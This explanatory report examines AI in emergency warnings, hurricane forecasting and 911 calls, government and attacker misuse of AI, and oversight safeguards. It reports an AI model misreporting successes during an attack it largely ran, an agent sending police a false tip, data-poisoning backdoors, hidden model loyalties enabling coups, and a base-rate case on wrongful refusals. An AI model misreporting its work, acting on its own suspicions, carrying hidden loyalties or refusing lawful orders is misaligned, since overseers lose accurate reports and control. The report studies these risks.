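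The agency knew at once that this was a mistake, and at 8:12 it cancelled the alert. Cancelling stopped the message from reaching more phones but did not notify people who already had it. The first official notice on social media came at 8:20, according to *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* by the FCC, the US communications regulator. The correction went out over the alert system only at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. Officials had the authority to send it themselves, but they wanted advice from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which did not answer their first call. This timeline comes from *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG).

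Detecting the error in Hawaii's false missile alert took almost no time, and nearly all of the delay came from deciding how to send a correction. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) testified for the regulator that the agency's checklist had no step for correcting a false alert. A second person's approval would have prevented the mistake, because nobody else in the drill believed the attack was real. Phone companies could not have stopped the message, since the system gives them no discretion to question an alert. In *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, Fowlkes (2018) told Congress that Hawaii then began requiring two people to approve alerts.

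The inspector found more broadly that FEMA did not require alert software to let users preview or cancel a message. Monterey Park, California, once sent a live alert instead of a test and had no way to cancel it. Canada was even slower to correct an error in 2020, when Ontario took 108 minutes to retract a false alert about a nuclear plant, according to Rozdilsky and Baldasaro.

On 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County officials tried to warn people near the Kenneth Fire, but the alert went countywide, to nearly 10 million people. The outline of the danger zone had failed to upload, probably because of a network disruption, and the Genasys alert software gave the county no warning that it was missing. The county cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later, according to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (Office of Congressman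 Robert Garcia, 2025). A safer design would block any alert without a map area. Genasys has since added safeguards.

Alerts continued after the cancellation. Good Morning America quotes a county email that describes "unsolicited countywide IPAWS Alerts throughout the night" although the county had no active alerts, and says that every effort to stop them had so far failed. Garcia's report attributes the duplicates partly to overloaded networks and the lack of a unique identifier for each message. For those hours, the people accountable for the warnings could not stop them, though no AI or attacker was involved. An FCC order (2026) proposes a universal identifier to prevent duplicates.

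That same week, people in real danger from two other fires, which killed more than 30 people, got their warnings late. An outside review blamed the delays on a lack of resources and outdated alert policies, according to Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025). The review, Los Angeles County's *Los Angeles Windstorm and Fire Event Alert and Evacuations After Action Review*, calls the rules on who could order an evacuation "unclear and contradictory". It left out the false alert, and a county official defended the omission by saying that the alert concerned a different fire, KNX News reports. But residents got all of these messages on the same phones, and a person who had just received a false one had some reason to doubt the next.

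On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake warning system, automatically sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the alert to five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications with the processing centres, one had malfunctioned, and one had picked up city noise. Because three of the five shared a fault, their apparent agreement was not independent confirmation of an earthquake. Redundant safety channels in a reactor can similarly fail from one cause.

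An official told KQED that this was the system's first completely false alert of its kind. Automation is still the right choice for earthquake warnings, because shaking can arrive within seconds, before anyone could approve a warning, and a false one mostly makes people crouch under a table for a minute. A false missile warning does far more harm, and a second person can check it in less time than a missile takes to arrive.

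### AI hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models in its forecasts since June 2025. Traditional models solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move, which takes hours on a supercomputer. AI models learn patterns from decades of weather data and produce a forecast in minutes. The three-day forecasts of the best AI model, made by Google DeepMind, are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

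The National Hurricane Center relied heavily on DeepMind's model for Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. Physics-based models gave differing forecasts, but mostly predicted a weaker storm on a different track. From their first advisory, forecasters followed DeepMind's model and predicted a Category 2 hurricane, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that conventional models had pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, but Isaias struck near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm, as DeepMind's model had indicated.

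A year earlier, about three days before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica, the model had given forecasters confidence that the storm would strengthen rapidly. For the first time, the center predicted Category 5 for a storm that had only just become a Category 1 hurricane (Freedman, 2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*).

Results over a whole season are better evidence than two successes, which could be luck. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reports preliminary figures for 13 storms in 2025. Five days ahead, DeepMind's model misplaced the storm by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main US physics model. The comparison left out the European physics model, which usually performs better than the US one. But DeepMind's model also beat the center's human forecasts, so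 forecasters who override it will sometimes make the forecast worse.

Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, told KJZZ that nobody knows why these models get a forecast right or wrong. This is a weakness, because a forecaster who understands how a model reaches its forecasts can spot conditions in which it will fail. Forecasters can still compare a model's output with that of other models and with its past record, and the center does both. WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) describes how the center tested the AI tools with partners before using them for any operational decision.

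This check depends on keeping the other models. The center's director, Michael Brennan, found the AI models more consistent from one run to the next during Isaias. Its operations chief, Dan Brown, warns that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs. He also notes that the AI models trained on a baseline built with physics-based models. An agency that shut down its physics models to save money would lose its main independent comparison.

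DeepMind's model can generate 1,000 scenarios for each storm, which can be used to estimate the probability that the cost-loss rule needs. If 30 of the 1,000 flood a particular town, and such proportions have matched how often floods occurred in the past, the town faces a 3% risk. If its threshold for evacuating is 2%, it should evacuate, even though the most likely track misses it. The mayor would not see this risk on a map that shows only the most likely track.

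### Emergency calls and evacuation routes

In 2021, Blomberg and colleagues published the best-known trial of AI in emergency calls, which took place in Copenhagen. Their software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests, of which 654, or one in eight, were real. Dispatchers saw an alert for a random half of the flagged calls. They recognised 93.1% of the real arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it. This difference could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from slightly worse recognition to an improvement of about 7 percentage points.

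The dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of these arrests, so the software could add little. A less experienced call centre might benefit more, but that can't be assumed. Neither the review by Lee and colleagues nor the Swedish ambulance trial has since settled the question.

Call centres are adopting AI anyway, mostly for less critical work. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of US emergency call centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, though those only evaluating it may never buy it. The staff who responded wanted to start with routine tasks such as transcription and translation. In Milwaukee, software reviews recordings of every emergency call to check whether operators followed their training. Trainers used to review a random selection. The software is not used during calls, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* (2026). A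 mistake might therefore lead to an unfair staff review, but it would not delay an ambulance.

San Diego County has gone further and, since March 2026, has used an AI system to answer the sheriff's non-emergency line. People still answer all 911 emergency calls. Figueroa (2026), in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*, reports that the system diverted almost 20% of non-emergency calls from dispatchers in its first week. On one day, callers who still needed a dispatcher waited 128 seconds on average, compared with 211 on the same day a year earlier. The same dispatchers answer 911, so the time saved may help people in danger.

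Some people ring the non-emergency line in an emergency. Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls* explains that the system has to recognise these calls and transfer them to the 911 queue. The line gets nearly 400,000 calls a year. If 1 in 200 is an emergency and the system misses 1% of those, it will fail to transfer about 20 emergencies a year. Average waiting times would not show these errors. Human call-takers make them too, so the county should compare the two error rates.

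Software that directs traffic can also optimise for the wrong goal. During wildfires in December 2017, Los Angeles police asked drivers to avoid navigation apps, which were steering them onto streets that were empty because the neighbourhoods were burning. An AI tool for evacuation would need live information about the fire as well as the traffic. It would also need to coordinate its advice across drivers, because the fastest road for one car can jam and trap people if the tool sends 10,000 cars there.

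### Wrong answers, fake pictures and dead networks

Many people now check a warning by asking a chatbot. After a huge earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast in July 2025, the chatbot Grok told some users that Hawaii had cancelled its tsunami warning while the warning was still in force. Models have improved since then, but even a capable one will be wrong if it relies on a page that is ten minutes out of date. When asked about a current warning, a chatbot should show the official notice and when it was last updated, and should not give its own all-clear.

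Fake pictures can mislead agencies as well as residents. In December 2025, Britain's Network Rail stopped trains across a bridge in Lancaster after a picture, apparently made with AI, showed it badly damaged following a small earthquake. Inspectors found the bridge intact. Stopping the trains was reasonable, because a short delay does far less harm than a derailment. But if agencies respond this way, anyone with an image generator can cause a delay with little effort, and an agency that receives 50 such pictures during a real earthquake may not have enough inspectors to check them.

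Warnings also stop when a network or a supplier fails. A faulty upgrade at the Australian phone company Optus blocked hundreds of emergency calls in September 2025. After its false alert, Los Angeles County temporarily switched from Genasys to CodeRED, the product Paradise had used. Ten months later, a cyberattack disabled CodeRED for local governments across the United States. A backup from a second supplier is useful only if the county can still operate it and the two products do not depend on the same network.

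Older technology can fill some of the gap. Congressional Research Service (2025) describes a bill that would require AM radio in every new car made in the United States, so that alerts could reach people when wireless and internet systems are down. AI forecasting could also be a useful fallback, since some models run on a desktop computer and would still work if a supercomputer were lost.

### The cost of going without AI

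An agency that rejects AI until somebody can fully explain it also puts people at risk. Suppose a coastal city of 200,000 needs 60 hours to evacuate, and officials will give the order only when the forecast reaches a certain accuracy. The older models reach it 48 hours before the storm arrives. If people leave at a steady rate, 40,000 are still in the city when it hits. If an AI model reaches the same accuracy a day earlier, officials have 72 hours and everyone can leave.

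AI's benefit is greatest in forecasting, where it has a measured advantage and people have hours to examine its output. The benefit is much smaller in approving a missile alert, because AI would save perhaps a minute and a mistake could frighten a whole state. Floods at night are a harder case. Kerr County officials had the authority to send a warning but sent none over the federal system. An automatic alert triggered by a fast-rising river might have woken people asleep in its path. Such alerts would also wake people on some nights when the water did not reach their homes, and the county would have to explain each false alarm well enough that people left their phones on.

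## Deliberate misuse by governments, insiders and attackers

Misuse is harm done by a system that works as directed, when the person directing it has a wrongful aim or no right to direct it. For example, a mayor might tell the operators of a flood-warning system to leave out a district that votes for the other party. The residents would get no warning, just as if somebody had set the system's threshold too high, but nobody would have lost control of the system. An off switch gives little protection against misuse if the wrongdoer controls it.

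### Who gives the orders

Governments have already used such software against people's rights. In Xinjiang, in western China, police fed data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits into a platform that flagged people as suspicious. According to a leaked official bulletin, it flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 to camps for "education and training" and put another 706 in criminal detention, so about two-thirds were detained. China's government called the leaked documents a fabrication. Human Rights Watch examined the police app in 2019 and found that it treated unusually high electricity use, among other things, as grounds for investigation. Rules like that need hardly any AI. The camps held people without trial, so nobody could contest a flag in court.

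Software also makes selective prosecution easier. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained protester. Police saw pictures online, apparently used facial recognition to trace him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him for holding a solo demonstration without notice. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Few police forces would spend days tracing someone over a cardboard figure, but a camera network can search for one more face with almost no extra work. Moscow also used its cameras to enforce quarantine during the Covid emergency, and Reuters later found that police were using them to detain people before protests.

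An insider has some authority but exceeds it. Over about four months in 2023, the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, used number-plate cameras to look up his former girlfriend's car 164 times and her new boyfriend's 64 times. He entered false reasons for the searches, such as a missing child. The cameras worked correctly and the software logged every search, but logging did not prevent the misuse.

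Outsiders have no authority, so they have to deceive people or break into systems. In 2025 a California judge, Victoria Kolakowski, threw out a housing lawsuit after she found that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake, an AI-generated video, as a witness's testimony. She had noticed that the witness spoke in a monotone and repeated the same expressions. Better forgeries will not have those flaws. Deepfakes also give people an excuse to deny real evidence. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers suggested that recordings of Elon Musk might be deepfakes, an argument the judge called deeply troubling.

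An attacker can also corrupt the data that a model learns from. In October 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number needed did not grow with the size of the model, up to the largest they tested. Gibberish is easy to notice, and the researchers did not establish whether so few documents could also cause subtler changes, such as making a model misidentify one kind of building.

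Taking over a system can be even simpler. In April 2017 an intruder set off all 156 of Dallas's emergency sirens around midnight, and the city's emergency line received about 4,400 calls in a few hours. The attack involved no AI. Stuxnet had already shown that attackers could also falsify what operators see on their screens.

When an insider misuses AI, their superiors usually want to stop it, and nearly everyone wants to stop an attacker. But when a government misuses AI, the people who would normally stop the misuse may be the ones ordering it. The remaining protection often comes from the people who have to carry out the orders.

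### Orders that people could refuse

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building anyway and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, less than three hours after he declared it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said the vote had been possible because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

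AI could weaken this restraint. Set out step by step, the reasoning is:

1. A government needs many people's help to carry out unlawful orders on a large scale. Clerks compile the lists, police make the arrests, judges sign the papers and soldiers guard the buildings.
2. Some of these people refuse, stall or tell a journalist, and a ruler who expects this is less likely to give the order.
3. AI can do a growing share of their work.
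4. An AI system built to obey does not refuse.
5. Rulers will therefore need fewer willing people, and refusal will restrain them less.

Suppose an operation needs 500 people, each with a 1% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the chance that it goes ahead is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If software replaces all but 20 of them, the chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

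People do not decide independently, so this calculation exaggerates how well refusal has protected anyone. Officers watch what their colleagues do, and rulers promote loyal people and dismiss the others. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Plenty of people were willing to help, but the expense of paying one full-time officer for about every 180 citizens limits surveillance. AI could remove that limit even where nobody would have refused.

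The claim that AI can do the work is strongest for surveillance and prosecution, which consist largely of reading, sorting and writing. It is weaker for the use of force, because software can rank 10,000 suspects overnight but police still have to arrest them. Armed drones could reduce the need for people faster in killing than in arrest and detention.

Builders choose whether their AI systems will refuse harmful requests. Most commercial models already refuse some, so the fourth step holds only if somebody removes those refusals or never puts them in.

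### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers the extreme case of a small group using AI to seize control of a state. Davidson, of the Forethought Institute, discussed the paper at length with Filan (2025) in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

The paper identifies three ways advanced AI makes this easier. A head of state could have military and government systems built to be loyal to the leader rather than the law. A developer could hide a loyalty in a model that many institutions later adopt, and the model would behave normally until the developer needed that loyalty. And a few people inside a company or government could have sole access to systems far better at planning, persuasion or cyberattack than anyone else's. The hidden loyalty is the most troubling for an institution that buys its software, because the buyer might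 test the model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

Institutions have more power to restrain a ruler before he has machines that obey only him, when a legislature decides whether to pay for them and who may command them. In South Korea, parliament voted to lift President Yoon's martial law and the Constitutional Court later removed him from office, but parliament could vote only because soldiers did not clear the chamber in time. If Yoon had been able to send such machines instead, parliament might not have been able to vote.

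Another reply is that AI leaves records, but these help only if somebody independent can read them. A minister can hint at an unlawful order in conversation, whereas somebody has to give software an instruction, which the software can store. In Sedgwick, the log showed exactly how many searches the chief had made. However, the Post Office and Fujitsu had Horizon's error logs for years while innocent people went to prison. A government that runs AI on its own classified network could keep the logs from everyone else.

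Both replies make a sudden coup in an established democracy look unlikely as long as armies still consist mainly of people. They are less reassuring about a slower change, in which a government needs fewer officials each year and no single step looks like a seizure of power.

Plotters would also put themselves at risk, because they would have to give the AI a great deal of power while removing the people who could otherwise keep it in check. If the AI's goals differed from theirs, they could lose control of the state they had just seized.

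### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop limits on what the US government could do with its AI model Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

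Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. US agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a detailed picture of anybody's life. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence but said that current models were too unreliable to run them. The company had offered to help improve their reliability.

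According to the German broadcaster DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either of the forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons without human involvement. The dispute was therefore largely about who decides which uses are allowed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Another official, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had suggested in a meeting that the military could phone the company in real time to ask for an exception. That would be unworkable for a crew with one minute to act, such as the Patriot crew of 2003. Anthropic replied in March that it had never wanted a part in operational decisions and that its two prohibitions concerned broad areas of use.

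On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that somebody could use to sabotage national security systems, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude, so a dispute about weapons and surveillance also affected a nuclear safety agency.

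Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. On 4 March, one day after the department formally labelled the company a risk, Michael had told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

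In Washington, the appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change it through updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

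The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, since every developer trains its models and can change the next version. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Neomi Rao, one of the majority judges, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Her description also applies to the products that replaced Claude.

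The Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, after missing its own August deadline. Until about a week before the announcement, it was still using Claude for, among other things, military operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Claude was built into Maven, the targeting platform, and was hard to remove. For more than seven months, the military therefore relied in wartime on a product it officially considered a security risk.

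Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government urged the judges on 18 November to refuse, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) expects them to agree, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling against the wider ban also stands.

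### Whether a supplier should set the limits

Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. If Anthropic may forbid autonomous weapons, another supplier with different politics could forbid helping an ally, and a country's defence policy would depend on which company's software it had bought. According to Parloff (2026), government lawyers in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* also worried about undisclosed guardrails that enforce a company's private morality. That worry is reasonable, because an officer can plan around a written restriction but not around a hidden one that makes the model do worse work on tasks its maker disapproves of.

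The supplier can argue that it knows how its product fails and that nobody should have to sell a product for a use they consider dangerous. Allowing "all lawful uses" also protects people only as well as the law does, and the executive branch usually interprets the law first, often in secret. A supplier that refuses is like a clerk who will not compile a list. The refusal does little harm to a government that is free to buy elsewhere, but a government allowed to ruin the supplier can deter others from refusing.

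Elected legislatures are best placed to set these limits, because they can bind both the supplier and the executive. Until they do, it seems legitimate for a supplier to state restrictions openly in a contract and for a government to buy from someone else. Hidden restrictions are much harder to defend, and so are government punishments of a supplier that go far beyond ending the contract.

OpenAI's contracts suggest that the two sides might have been able to reach an agreement. The company says its Pentagon work excludes mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses and says companies should inform decisions about those uses, not make them alone.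 Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing how anyone checks that the military follows the terms.

### What AI companies have caught

AI companies publish reports on customers they catch misusing their models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including emergency services and government bodies, and to demand money from them. That November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few. Claude carried out most of the operation, and people stepped in only for a handful of decisions. Claude also reported successes it had not achieved, so the attackers had to check its results.

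OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help drafting a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim people whom the Xinjiang platform had targeted. OpenAI saw only this drafting work and had no evidence that anyone built the system.

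These reports are good evidence that people attempt such misuse but poor evidence of how common it is. A company can monitor only its own service, and it chooses which cases to publish. It cannot monitor people who run an open model on their own computers, and it may not be able to monitor governments either. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the version of Claude for national security agencies recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Company reports will therefore describe many cases involving criminals and foreign spies but very little of what a government does with a model on its own network.

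### Obedience and refusal

A system that always obeys is easier to control because people can correct or stop it whenever they want. It also obeys a corrupt official or a successful intruder. A system that judges its orders might refuse to help with a coup, but it might also refuse a lawful order, which would take some control away from the people accountable for the operation.

Suppose 1 order in 1,000 is unlawful, and a system refuses 90% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it rightly refuses 90 and wrongly refuses 999, so about 92% of its refusals are mistakes. The same base-rate problem makes most missile alarms false. The harm from these mistakes depends on the task, since a clerk can write a document by hand if a drafting tool wrongly refuses, but a ship's crew may die if a system wrongly refuses an order during a missile attack.

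The system also has to recognise an unlawful order, which is often impossible from the order alone. "List everyone who visited this address last month" could come from a murder inquiry or from a campaign against the opposition. In the November 2025 case, the attackers deceived Claude about their purpose. Petrov could doubt a warning because he had information that the warning system lacked, but a model may have only the information supplied by the person giving the orders.

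Separating refusal from resistance removes part of the conflict. A clerk can decline to stamp a document without hiding the stamp, forging a different document or locking the manager out. An AI system could likewise refuse a task openly and still let people inspect it, shut it down or give the task to someone else. The accountable people would keep most of their control, and a wrongdoer would at least have to find another way. A system that also acted on its own suspicions could cause harm, as the agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip might have done.

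Refusal by AI models gives weaker protection against misuse than refusal by people does. Each of 500 clerks decides separately whether to obey an order, so a ruler has to overcome or replace those who refuse one at a time. If 500 copies of one model do the clerks' work instead, they will mostly make the same choice, and whoever retrains the model can remove all their refusals at once.

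## Safeguards meant to keep people in control

Anyone who retrains a model can remove its refusals, so public institutions also need safeguards outside the model. Institutions can limit what a system can do, keep independent logs, give somebody the power to stop it and practise working without it. Each safeguard prevents only some failures. A block on submitting web forms would have prevented the false tip to the Philadelphia police, but it would not help when a judge signs a draft unread. An institution therefore needs to work out how its system could fail before it chooses safeguards.

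### Finding failures in advance

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on the control loop. Leveson and Thomas describe four steps. A team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. It then maps who controls what, looks for unsafe orders, and looks for their causes.

A county might buy an AI tool that proposes which zones to evacuate during a wildfire. An emergency manager would approve or change the proposal, and alert software would send the order to residents' phones. The losses to avoid are deaths, needless disruption and damage to public trust in warnings.

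A hazard is a condition of the system that will lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. The county must be able to influence it, so "people are still in a zone when the fire reaches it" is a hazard in this sense, but a strong wind is not. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that everyone must be out of a zone before the fire can reach it. The team also writes a constraint for when this fails, such as requiring the county to find out who is trapped and send help.

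The constraint implies a deadline for proposing an evacuation. If a zone has 2,400 cars and its only road carries 1,200 an hour, emptying it takes two hours. Residents might need 30 minutes to get ready, the manager might need 15 minutes to approve and send the order, and the tool's fire map might be 30 minutes old. The tool would then have to propose evacuating the zone at least 3 hours and 15 minutes before the fire arrives. A forecast that becomes reliable only two hours before the fire arrives would come too late.

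In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. The diagram can expose a missing connection. For example, the manager gets information about the fire from cameras and fire crews but may have no way to learn whether residents received the order.

The third step is to go through the ways each order could be unsafe. The fourth is to ask why that would happen, and the answers become requirements for the design.

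| Unsafe order | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tells Zone 12 to leave | Smoke blocks the cameras, and the tool shows zones without data as safe | Zones without data have their own colour |
| Zone 9 leaves needlessly and its cars block Zone 12's road | The tool assesses each zone separately | The tool checks the total traffic on each road |
| The order comes after the road has closed | The manager waits for the tool's next update | The manager can order an evacuation without the tool |
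| The county lifts the order while the fire can still turn back | The tool's forecast covers only six hours | A fire crew has to confirm that the zone is safe |

The team also looks for ways a correct order could fail to take effect, as happened when Los Angeles County's alert lost the outline of its danger zone.

According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA found all the causes that older methods found in comparisons, and many more, at lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and Barrett and colleagues point out that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find everything. The result also depends on who does the analysis. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) proposes inviting outsiders committed to the public interest to help map the system. In the wildfire example, a resident without a car would probably notice that the deadline calculation counts only cars.

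### Limits on what a system can do

Stix and colleagues propose limits on where an institution uses an AI system, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do. An institution can set these limits without understanding the model, and without waiting for researchers to agree on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or how advanced they would have to be.

The place of use includes both the organisation and the task. Scanning old documents for an army carries much less risk than helping it choose targets. Stix and colleagues call a use high-stakes if a malfunction would probably do severe harm and could spread before people had time to respond. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

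A system's affordances are the things it can reach, such as an internet connection or an email account. Its permissions determine what it may do with them. For example, a system might be able to open a social media site and read posts but have no permission to publish any. For each affordance and permission, the institution should ask whether the task requires it and what harm it would make possible. The institution should repeat this review at regular intervals and whenever the system changes.

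The wildfire tool has to read fire maps and traffic data, but it does not need a connection to the alert software. Without that connection, the tool cannot send an evacuation order directly, even if it malfunctions or an intruder takes it over. But somebody then has to copy the approved zones into the alert software, which takes time, and they might make mistakes. The county could instead let the tool prepare a draft alert that only a person can send.

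Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen such limits, because a system that can do less is less useful. They also worry that a very capable system might persuade people to give it more access. A more immediate weakness is that these limits do little to prevent passive loss of control. A bail score printed on a sheet of paper can influence a judge even if the system that produced it has no access to anything else.

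### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission gives examples for courts in *Administration of justice and democratic processes* and for emergency services in *Essential Services*. For infrastructure, the high-risk category covers safety components, according to the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*. It excludes tools that only inform people or improve efficiency, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

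| Domain | High-risk | Free of the high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Drafting judgments; suggesting how the law applies to the facts of a case | Transcribing hearings; assigning cases to judges by workload |
| Emergency services | Ranking emergency calls by urgency; recommending where to send crews | Transcribing calls; forecasting floods and fires |
| Infrastructure | Safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating | Tools that only reduce costs or improve performance |

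Under the EU AI Act, AI in a nuclear plant's protection system would probably count as high-risk because the plant supplies electricity, while an assistant that searches manuals probably would not. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover targeting software such as Maven.

The wildfire tool is harder to classify. The emergency category covers software that evaluates emergency calls or helps to dispatch "emergency first response services", as quoted in RAYVN's *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act*. A tool that proposes evacuation zones helps to move residents, not crews, so its supplier could argue that the category excludes it. That exclusion would be strange, because drawing a zone wrongly could kill more people than sending the wrong fire engine.

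The Commission can class a system as high-risk even when a person makes the final decision, as it does with software that ranks waiting calls for a call-taker. But it exempts software that interprets flood or wildfire risk to help position crews in advance, on the grounds that analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the output. This exemption assumes that their confirmation is a real check, which automation bias puts in doubt.

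Article 14 of the Act says that suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state

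The institution that uses the system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. The waiver weakens the protection where a wrong match is most likely to lead to someone losing their liberty.

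These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses in courts, infrastructure and emergency services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys. The delay gives suppliers more time to prepare, but until December 2027 the Act's oversight requirements won't apply to a court that adopts drafting software.

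### Duties on AI developers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law, requires companies that develop the most capable models to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risks, including loss of control. Stix and colleagues note that the law also counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should identify, respond to and report. The EU Code of Practice requires such companies to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of their models.

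Neither defines loss of control completely enough to guide consistent oversight, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026). Both also leave out much of what courts and emergency services use, such as a bail score or a flood model from a small supplier. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against catastrophic AI risks as uncertain.

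### Who can give a stop order

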